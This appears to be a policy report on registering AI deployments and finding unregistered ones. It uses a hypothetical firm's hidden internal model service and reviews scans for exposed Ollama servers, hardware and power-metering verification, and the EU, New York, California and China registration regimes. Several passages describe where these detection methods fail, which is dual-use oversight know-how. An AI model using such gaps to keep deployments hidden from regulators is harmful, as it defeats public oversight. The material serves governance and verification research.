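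The estimate is also too low when hidden systems are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 endpoints, 60 run by careless users and 40 by careful users, and each search has a 90% chance of finding each of the 60 and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40. Each search would find about 58 endpoints, and about 49 would turn up in both, which gives an estimate of about 69 instead of 100.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If one search lists endpoints by name and the other by number, the reviewer may recognise only 40 of the 48 matches, and the estimate rises to 120. Endpoints that start or stop between the two searches can also reduce the overlap. Once the reviewer has ruled out these errors, Larkfield should treat the estimate as a minimum. It will be more accurate if the two searches use methods that tend to miss different endpoints, such as metering electricity and interviewing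 staff.

### Scans for exposed model servers

Anyone can search the public internet for AI systems. Several research teams have looked for Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own machine. By default, only software on the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet, and it has no built-in login.

For *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 2025), Cisco used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find machines that appeared to run Ollama, then sent them a simple test question. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports 293 days of scanning with the internet-search company Censys. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily probes of the whole IPv4 internet (the older and more widely used address system) over a year, with results for 362 days.

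| Study | Number found | Share open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1,139 servers | 18.8% answered the test question without a login; the rest were reachable but had no model running |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 hosts | No exact figure |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 addresses over the year, 16,059 on the last day | All answered a request for information without a login, because the study counted no others |

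Cisco's figure of 18.8% understates the problem. Cisco's researchers warn that strangers could upload models to the idle servers or change their settings. Xu and colleagues sent no questions to the models, so their study doesn't show how many would have answered.

The large totals accumulate over many months, so they are easy to misread as the number of servers online at once. On an average day, Xu and colleagues found about 13,000 addresses. They saw 26% of the addresses on only one day, and half on no more than five days. Some servers may have changed address and been counted more than once in the annual total. SentinelLABS similarly saw 36% of its hosts only once, while a core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

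A company that scans its own addresses should do so daily, because a monthly scan has only about a one-in-six chance of finding a server that is exposed for five days.

The search method may also affect the results. Cisco found more exposed servers in the United States (37%) than in China (23%). Xu and colleagues recorded more observations in China (29%) than in the United States (22%), and The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share in the SentinelLABS study at a little over 30%. Part of the difference may come from Shodan's coverage, since Cisco could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed.

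All these counts leave out servers behind firewalls. Xu and colleagues also missed servers that required a login, used a port other than Ollama's usual one or had only an address in the newer IPv6 system. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports one confirmed exposed Ollama server among IPv6 gateway devices. Gateways direct traffic and rarely run AI models, so this result is weak evidence about the rest of the IPv6 internet.

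Searching for certificates would not find all the missing deployments. Xu and colleagues tried to make a secure connection to each address on the usual web port, and only 14% of the addresses completed it. Many of the servers had already gone by then, because the test took place after the year had ended, but the figure still suggests that many had no certificate.

An exposed server may also be authorised. The scans show only that a stranger can reach it, and they often don't reveal who owns it. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of its results. Hosting companies can identify the owners more easily. Ten of them accounted for 47% of the observations by Xu and colleagues, who suggest that these companies check their customers for exposed servers and warn them.

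None of these scans would find Larkfield's research service, which accepts requests only from the company network.

### How much AI do people use at work without approval?

Surveys suggest unapproved use is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees said they regularly used AI tools for work. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools.

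The samples are large, but the respondents may not resemble the whole workforce, and some may hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey, which would make the figures too low. Microsoft also sells approved AI tools to employers, so it benefits if they worry about unapproved ones. Some employers let workers bring their own tools, so this isn't always against the rules.

Other common figures come from narrower groups. IBM found that one in five organisations had suffered a security breach involving unapproved AI, but it studied only organisations that had had breaches, so the share among all organisations could be much lower. A security company examined nearly 10,000 software developers' computing environments and found that 51% had at least one server for connecting AI to tools and data. The company measured this directly, so the figure doesn't depend on people's honesty, but developers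 are unusually likely to install such software, and some of it may have been approved. The same company says that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI use, but it based that figure on customers who were already paying it to find the rest.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review covering critical infrastructure, cites Australian evidence of widespread unapproved use, but it relies largely on industry surveys. Independent evidence is scarcer. In interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found secret use at companies that had banned generative AI. Some participants depended on the tools to keep up at work and had to either hide them or give them up. The sample is too small and specialised to estimate how common secret use is, but it shows one reason why a ban can lead people to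 hide their use.

Most of the reported use also doesn't belong on a register of deployments. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot may break the rules and leak secrets, but the chatbot's owner runs the endpoint. The employee becomes an operator when she sets up her own agent or model server. The surveys rarely separate using a chatbot from running a system, so Larkfield should not treat 44% as an estimate of how many of its staff run unregistered systems.

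### When the organisation controls all its records

Reconciliation works inside Larkfield only if its leaders want it to. They could leave the research service out of the register and tell staff to count its hours as ordinary testing. A regulator would then need evidence from people and equipment that the leaders don't control, including the outside keyholder described earlier.

Chip makers' sales records are one source of evidence about unregistered deployments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities compare these records with the clusters that companies declare, while international inspectors check samples. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite data from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.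 Much of the remainder probably belongs to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips could be unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software recognised every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts is roughly the power needed for 10,000 high-end chips. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container and use too little electricity to stand out among millions of ordinary businesses. Larkfield's cluster has about 1,400 accelerators, so a satellite search might miss it.

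Sales records and satellites can reveal hidden machines, but not a hidden service running on known machines. To detect such a service, Baker and colleagues propose putting electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, with seals and cameras to show tampering. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

An outside meter might also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by an AI chip while it was idle, training a model or answering requests. A detector trained only on the permitted activities, idling and answering requests, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows when the chip was doing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But the research service mostly answers requests,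 as the customer interface does, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the detector could tell an unregistered service from a registered one.

Hosting companies can tell a regulator who has rented machines, how many and for how long. This information would reveal a service that Larkfield's leaders had moved to another company's data centre, unless they had rented the machines under a false name. To catch this, the hosting company would have to check who was really paying. Its records still wouldn't cover machines in Larkfield's own building.

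People inside the company may know things that meters cannot detect. Suppose each of the research service's forty users has a 2% chance of reporting it during a year, and each decides independently. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If only five people knew about the service, it would be about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, and the decisions may not be independent, because loyalty or fear could affect everyone at once. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively easy to start, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

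The forty researchers may also not realise there is anything to report. They use the service every day and could reasonably assume Larkfield has told the regulator. Larkfield should have to show every user the service's entry number, and the regulator should let staff check confidentially whether the entry exists.

An inspector can follow up a report by visiting without notice, counting the running machines and asking several employees separately what each machine does. If the inspector finds an unlisted endpoint, the tests described earlier may help identify its model.

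### Privacy and trade secrets

Searching for unregistered deployments can invade people's privacy. Researchers cited by Canale and Soulis reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. An employer that analysed traffic this closely might learn about an employee's illness while looking for an unapproved agent. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to avoid this. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or files. It records that a secret access key exists without copying it, and it shows the user a notice when it finds an agent. Larkfield would rarely need more information than this detector collects to correct its register.

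Companies also have reasons to limit outside inspections, since detailed power readings might reveal when Larkfield is training a new model and how large it is. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site, under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce receipts for their work, which would let a company prove that its declared jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity without revealing each job's details. Companies don't yet have the hardware for this. Until they do, the regulator could ask for monthly totals and send an inspector to examine individual jobs only when the unexplained hours exceed the metering error.

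## Registration duties in law and how well they are met

Larkfield's research service could lawfully be missing from every official register, because registration laws cover only some developers, models and uses. The EU's database is for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. New York registers the largest developers of frontier models, and China registers generative AI services offered to the public. California imposes duties much like New York's but keeps no register.

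| | European Union | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of systems for listed uses; public bodies that use them | Large frontier developers | Nobody registers; large frontier developers send reports | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
| What an entry covers | One system, or one public body's use of it | One developer | No entries | One service, or one application built on a filed model |
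| When | Before sale or use, in practice probably from December 2027 | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Reports normally every three months | Before launch |
| Who can read it | Anyone, except for policing, migration and border control | The state regulator receives it | The state's emergency office receives the reports | Authorities publish lists of filed services |
| Is approval needed? | No | No | No | Yes, in practice |
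| Penalty for not filing | For providers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1,000 a day | Up to $1 million per violation | Warning, order to correct, or suspension |

### The EU database

*Article 49* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's version of 27 July 2026, requires providers to register themselves and their high-risk systems in a central database before selling the systems or putting them into service. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, but private companies that only use one don't have to.

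Suppose Larkfield sells a city council and a bank a tool for ranking job applicants. Larkfield registers the tool once in the database. The council selects that entry and adds its own, while the bank files nothing. A rejected applicant could therefore learn from the database that the council uses the tool, but not that the bank does.

Under Article 26 of the Act, the council would also have to check that Larkfield had registered the tool. If Larkfield hadn't, the council could not use the tool and would have to inform Larkfield or the distributor. Public bodies therefore help enforce registration, but this duty puts no pressure on a provider that sells only to private companies.

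According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database's website, a provider first registers as a company and proves its identity with documents that vary by country. It then fills in one form for each system and supplies the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside testing body.

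The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, the kind of data it uses, its status and the countries where it is available. Providers must keep this information up to date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* also shows. The annex doesn't require a network address or a hash, so an inspector couldn't use an entry to check which files an endpoint is running.

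According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, most of the database will be open to the public. The main exception covers systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which providers must register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers also don't have to describe the system's data and operating logic or upload its instructions in these entries. Secrecy may prevent criminals from learning how to evade a police system, but a traveller wrongly flagged by a border system also can't find out from the database that the system exists.

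Providers of AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure (road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity) register them with a national authority instead. The one sentence on this in Article 49 doesn't specify what the entry must contain or who may read it. Anyone who wanted a European total of these systems would have to ask all 27 member states, and their answers might not be comparable.

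The database isn't meant to list general-purpose models. Under Article 52, developers must notify the Commission about the most powerful ones, normally once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They have two weeks to do so, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. At 40% of its maximum speed, Larkfield's cluster performs about 1.44 × 10²⁴ calculations a month, so training a model on the whole cluster for seven months would cross the threshold. The Commission would then know about the model, but might not know about the research service that runs it without filters.

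### Providers that exempt their own systems

A system on the Annex III list isn't always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), its provider can conclude that it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Nobody has to approve that conclusion, but the provider must still register the system so that authorities can see who has claimed the exemption.

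The Commission proposed abolishing this duty. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create a loophole. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* reports that the final agreement restored the duty but required less information.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change law in July 2026. For exempted systems, it deleted the fields for a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and for the list of member states where the system is available. Providers must still name the condition they rely on.

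Larkfield could therefore write that its hiring tool performs "a narrow procedural task" and give no public explanation. It would still have to document its assessment, and national authorities could ask to see it. But journalists and rejected applicants can't ask for the document, and they no longer have the summary that might have shown them the claim was weak. Dropping the summary saves Larkfield little work, because it has already written the reasons down. Deleting the list of countries also makes it harder for national authorities to tell which entries concern them.

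The amendment also contains a drafting error, because Article 49 still requires the list of countries for some entries in the restricted section even though that field no longer exists.

### When the EU duty begins

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but left the start date for registration unclear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the start of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The registration duty is in Article 49, which is part of Section 5, and the amendment did not change that section's start date.

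Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* concludes that the duty to register these systems "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, also notes that companies may still have had to register by that date. The Commission appears to disagree. Its general *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act (European Commission) list registration among the obligations for high-risk systems and give December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same date for the Annex III rules but doesn't discuss the registration duty (Article 49) separately.

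The wording suggests that Article 49 applies from August 2026. The legislators listed the postponed sections by number and even made an exception for a single paragraph, Article 6(5), but they did not list Article 49.

The registration duty in Article 49 has little practical effect until the postponed sections apply. It covers high-risk systems, which Section 1 defines. The Act's large fines for providers depend on Article 16, which is in Section 3. Providers must also submit a declaration that the system meets the requirements of Section 2, which do not yet apply to it.

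The transitional rules also point towards the later date. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III takes effect will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If Chapter III takes effect on 2 December 2027, a company that launched a hiring tool in October 2026 would not have to register the tool unless it made such a change.

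On the most plausible reading, the duty has formally applied since August 2026, but providers are unlikely to be fined for ignoring it before December 2027. That isn't certain, because member states can set penalties for any breach of the Act, and the Commission's answers on its website don't bind the courts.

The transitional rules may matter more than the start date, since they could keep many systems out of the database for years. A company could launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unregistered, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. According to the amendment's introduction, one unit on the market before the deadline covers later units of the same type and model. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.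 Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar prediction.

The final deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. In August 2026 the Commission's answers wrongly gave this deadline as 31 December 2030, so a council that relied on them could comply almost five months late. The December date applies to AI components of certain large-scale EU IT systems.

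The exemption should be less useful to companies that change their products often. Larkfield updates its model 26 times a year, and one of those updates might count as a significant change. But Larkfield itself would first decide whether an update counted, and an authority that didn't know about the system would be unlikely to question that decision.

### A database of test entries

In August 2026, providers couldn't have relied on the database to register. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes the site as the official database, but the page is labelled "POC", for proof of concept.

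The entries confirm that the site was still a trial. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems. One, from a provider named "High Risk Test CY", had "TESTING DATA" entered as the information it used, and another had "ABC". A medical diagnosis system was listed under employment, and a system for managing water supplies was included although real safety systems for water belong in national registers. The Commission's *Deployments* page listed 22 uses by public bodies, including one by "HRAIS DEPLOYER1".

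Henning reports that the Commission now expects the database to be ready in the second half of 2027. That would leave at most five months before the December deadline, and possibly only a few weeks. Providers would need some of that time to prove their identity, and public bodies can't select a system until its provider has registered it.

None of this shows how many high-risk systems are in use in Europe. The 23 entries are mostly or entirely invented systems, so the total should not appear in any comparison of how well companies comply.

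### New York registers developers

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers that operate in the state must register by then. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services administers the scheme.

According to National Law Review, a frontier developer is one that has trained, has started training or intends to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes by the developer. A *large* frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

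Larkfield's own cluster performs about 1.44 × 10²⁴ calculations a month, so it would need almost six years to reach 10²⁶. Unless Larkfield rented far more computing power, it would not have to register in New York, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its research service was.

A developer above both thresholds files a *disclosure statement* and must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially. The statement describes the developer rather than each endpoint, so it wouldn't reveal a new internal service.

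Another duty does cover internal systems. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under the Department's current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, though a developer can agree a different schedule with the office. For a service that started on 1 January 2027, the summary for that quarter would be due on 30 April, 119 days later. The summary need not list every internal endpoint.

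These summaries still improve on a register that covers only public products. A regulator that reads about a new risk can ask which service creates it, and a company that leaves out a serious risk is responsible for a misleading document. But this works only if the regulator asks and the company has assessed the service.

The penalties are uneven. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to produce required documents, makes certain misleading statements, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. For failures in the disclosure statement, the separate penalty is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of that penalty comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Bad publicity might deter such a company more than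 the penalty would.

The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Private individuals can't sue under the Act, so enforcement will depend largely on that unit and the Department.

### California's reports

California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same thresholds as New York, 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

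The law doesn't require companies to register, so the state has no official list of those that ought to be reporting. If a company wrongly decides that it falls below a threshold and sends nothing, the state can't distinguish it from a company with no duty to report. New York's register allows the office to notice when a listed company misses a quarterly report, though a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt could also fail to register.

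SB 53 also shows why rules about "deployment" can miss internal systems. Developers must publish a report on a frontier model by the time they deploy it, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A service like Larkfield's, open only to the company's own researchers, wouldn't trigger that report. The confidential summaries are the main routine way for the state to learn about such use.

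### Filing in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its service if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

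A provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its security assessment, information about its training data, lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the material and tests the model, then passes the application to the national regulator. If the regulator accepts it, the service receives a filing number.

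The procedure works more like a licence than a "filing", the literal meaning of the Chinese term, because a provider can't lawfully launch until it receives a number. A technical standard from February 2024 requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

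Those risks range from discrimination to content that could undermine state power, so China uses the same permission to enforce both safety and censorship. Other governments could copy the procedure without the censorship, but the Chinese case shows that whoever controls authorisation can also influence what a system may tell people.

Applications that call a filed model have a simpler procedure. A company that builds a travel assistant on another firm's filed model registers the assistant with the local office and doesn't have to repeat the full assessment of the model. The assistant must display the model's name and filing number, so a user who receives a harmful answer can identify both the company that runs the application and the model behind it. The court in the AlienChat case needed to distinguish between the two.

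The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year. Local offices registered another 105 applications in 2024. By the end of 2025, the number of filed services had passed 700. These figures cover only successful filings, so they don't show how many providers applied and failed, or how many services operate without a filing number.

In June 2025 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products it considered unlawful, including applications and agents. The campaign targeted unfiled services as well as face-swapping tools and other abuses, so the figure is not a count of missing filings. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend its service.

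The Interim Measures don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. So Larkfield's research service would be exempt in China, even though China's regime is the strictest of the four for public chatbots.

### Registering models or regulating developers

McKernon and colleagues propose a national register of frontier models that falls between New York's approach and China's. Before deploying a model publicly, a developer would have to register its architecture, size, test results, and the computing power and data used to train it. Governments would learn much more than they do from a disclosure statement, without having to approve the model.

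The scheme's duty on businesses to use only registered models would probably work better than its $1,000 daily fine, because an unregistered developer would lose its market. A business such as a bank has its own reasons to obey the law and can look up an entry in a few minutes, whereas a regulator may need months to investigate a developer. The EU's rule for public authorities works the same way but covers fewer customers.

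Customer pressure does not affect systems that a company uses only internally. Larkfield's research service has no outside customers who could refuse to use it, and if Larkfield never released the model to the public, the duty to register it would never arise. A legislator could extend the duty by requiring registration before any use outside testing, including internal use. There would still be no outside customers to press for compliance, so somebody would have to inspect the company.

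*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to certain large developers as companies, rather than to each model that crosses a technical threshold. The rules could cover a company based on, for example, how much it spends on AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main reasons for basing rules on companies instead of individual models. First, training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it calculate for longer before it answers. Second, some of the gravest risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its research secrets and uses unreleased models internally. A rule that begins with one finished model is badly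 suited to those risks. They also want to spare small companies, which a model-based threshold could catch by accident.

The compute threshold produces strange results. A company that trained ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations each would have used nine times New York's threshold in total and still not be a frontier developer. The law would cover another company that trained a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁶. A rule based on total spending would cover both companies or neither.

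A company-level rule with a spending threshold may miss a small company that builds something dangerous. Such a company could take a powerful model that someone else has published and remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars, far below any spending threshold. Regulators would need other rules for it. A company-level rule also doesn't help an investigator identify the endpoint that caused an accident.

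The two proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus mainly on which companies the law should cover, and McKernon and colleagues on what the government should know about each model. A law could use developer size to decide who must file, then require those developers to list their deployments, including internal ones. Small companies would file nothing, and the largest could no longer hide an unfiltered service behind a single company entry. The paperwork would be modest if they grouped similar endpoints.

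### How complete are public registers?

Governments have kept registers of their own AI systems for several years, and auditors in some countries have checked them. The results are poor, even though public bodies have fewer commercial secrets to protect than AI companies do.

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. In *Focus on AI in central government*, published in October 2024, it reported 433 systems. Only 5% of them were in the public algorithm register. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

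The Dutch figure is unusually informative because the auditors made their own count of systems and compared it with the register. But they relied on organisations to report their systems, so the true total could be higher and the share in the register lower. The figure shows how incomplete a largely voluntary register can be. It doesn't measure how many officials broke a rule, because it includes experiments and organisations weren't legally required to enter every system.

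The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that there were only 33 records as of January 2025.

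The British figure can't be turned into a percentage because nobody had counted how many tools should have had records. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded, or about 32, already used AI. Some of their tools would have fallen outside the standard, but with 33 records after almost a year of a mandatory policy, departments appear to have been slow to comply. The policy is an internal government requirement with no fine for a missing record.

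American federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI use since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed them in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and some included uses the agencies later decided weren't AI.

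Another GAO report, from February 2024, looked at two cybersecurity systems in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one of them wasn't AI. The department had no adequate procedure for checking its own entries. Two systems are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a register can evidently include systems that don't belong in it while omitting others that do. Because these errors offset each other in the total, the total may look about right even when the entries are wrong.

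In July 2025 GAO reported that the AI uses listed in the inventories of 11 selected US agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The agencies were certainly using more AI, but some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, and the counts don't show how much.

| Register | Date of the evidence | Result | Did anyone make a separate count? |
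|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | October 2024 | 5% of 433 systems listed | Yes, through a survey by the auditors |
| United Kingdom | January 2025 | 33 records | No |
| United States | December 2023 | 15 of 20 inventories incomplete or inaccurate | No, the auditors checked the quality of the inventories |

Companies that must register under the EU or New York law will face fines if they don't, which may make them more diligent than these public bodies. They will also have more to lose by disclosing a system. The EU could find out which effect is stronger by copying the Dutch method. A year after the database opens, auditors could ask a random sample of employers, schools and public authorities which high-risk AI systems they use, then look for each one in the database, since counting the entries would not show how many are missing.
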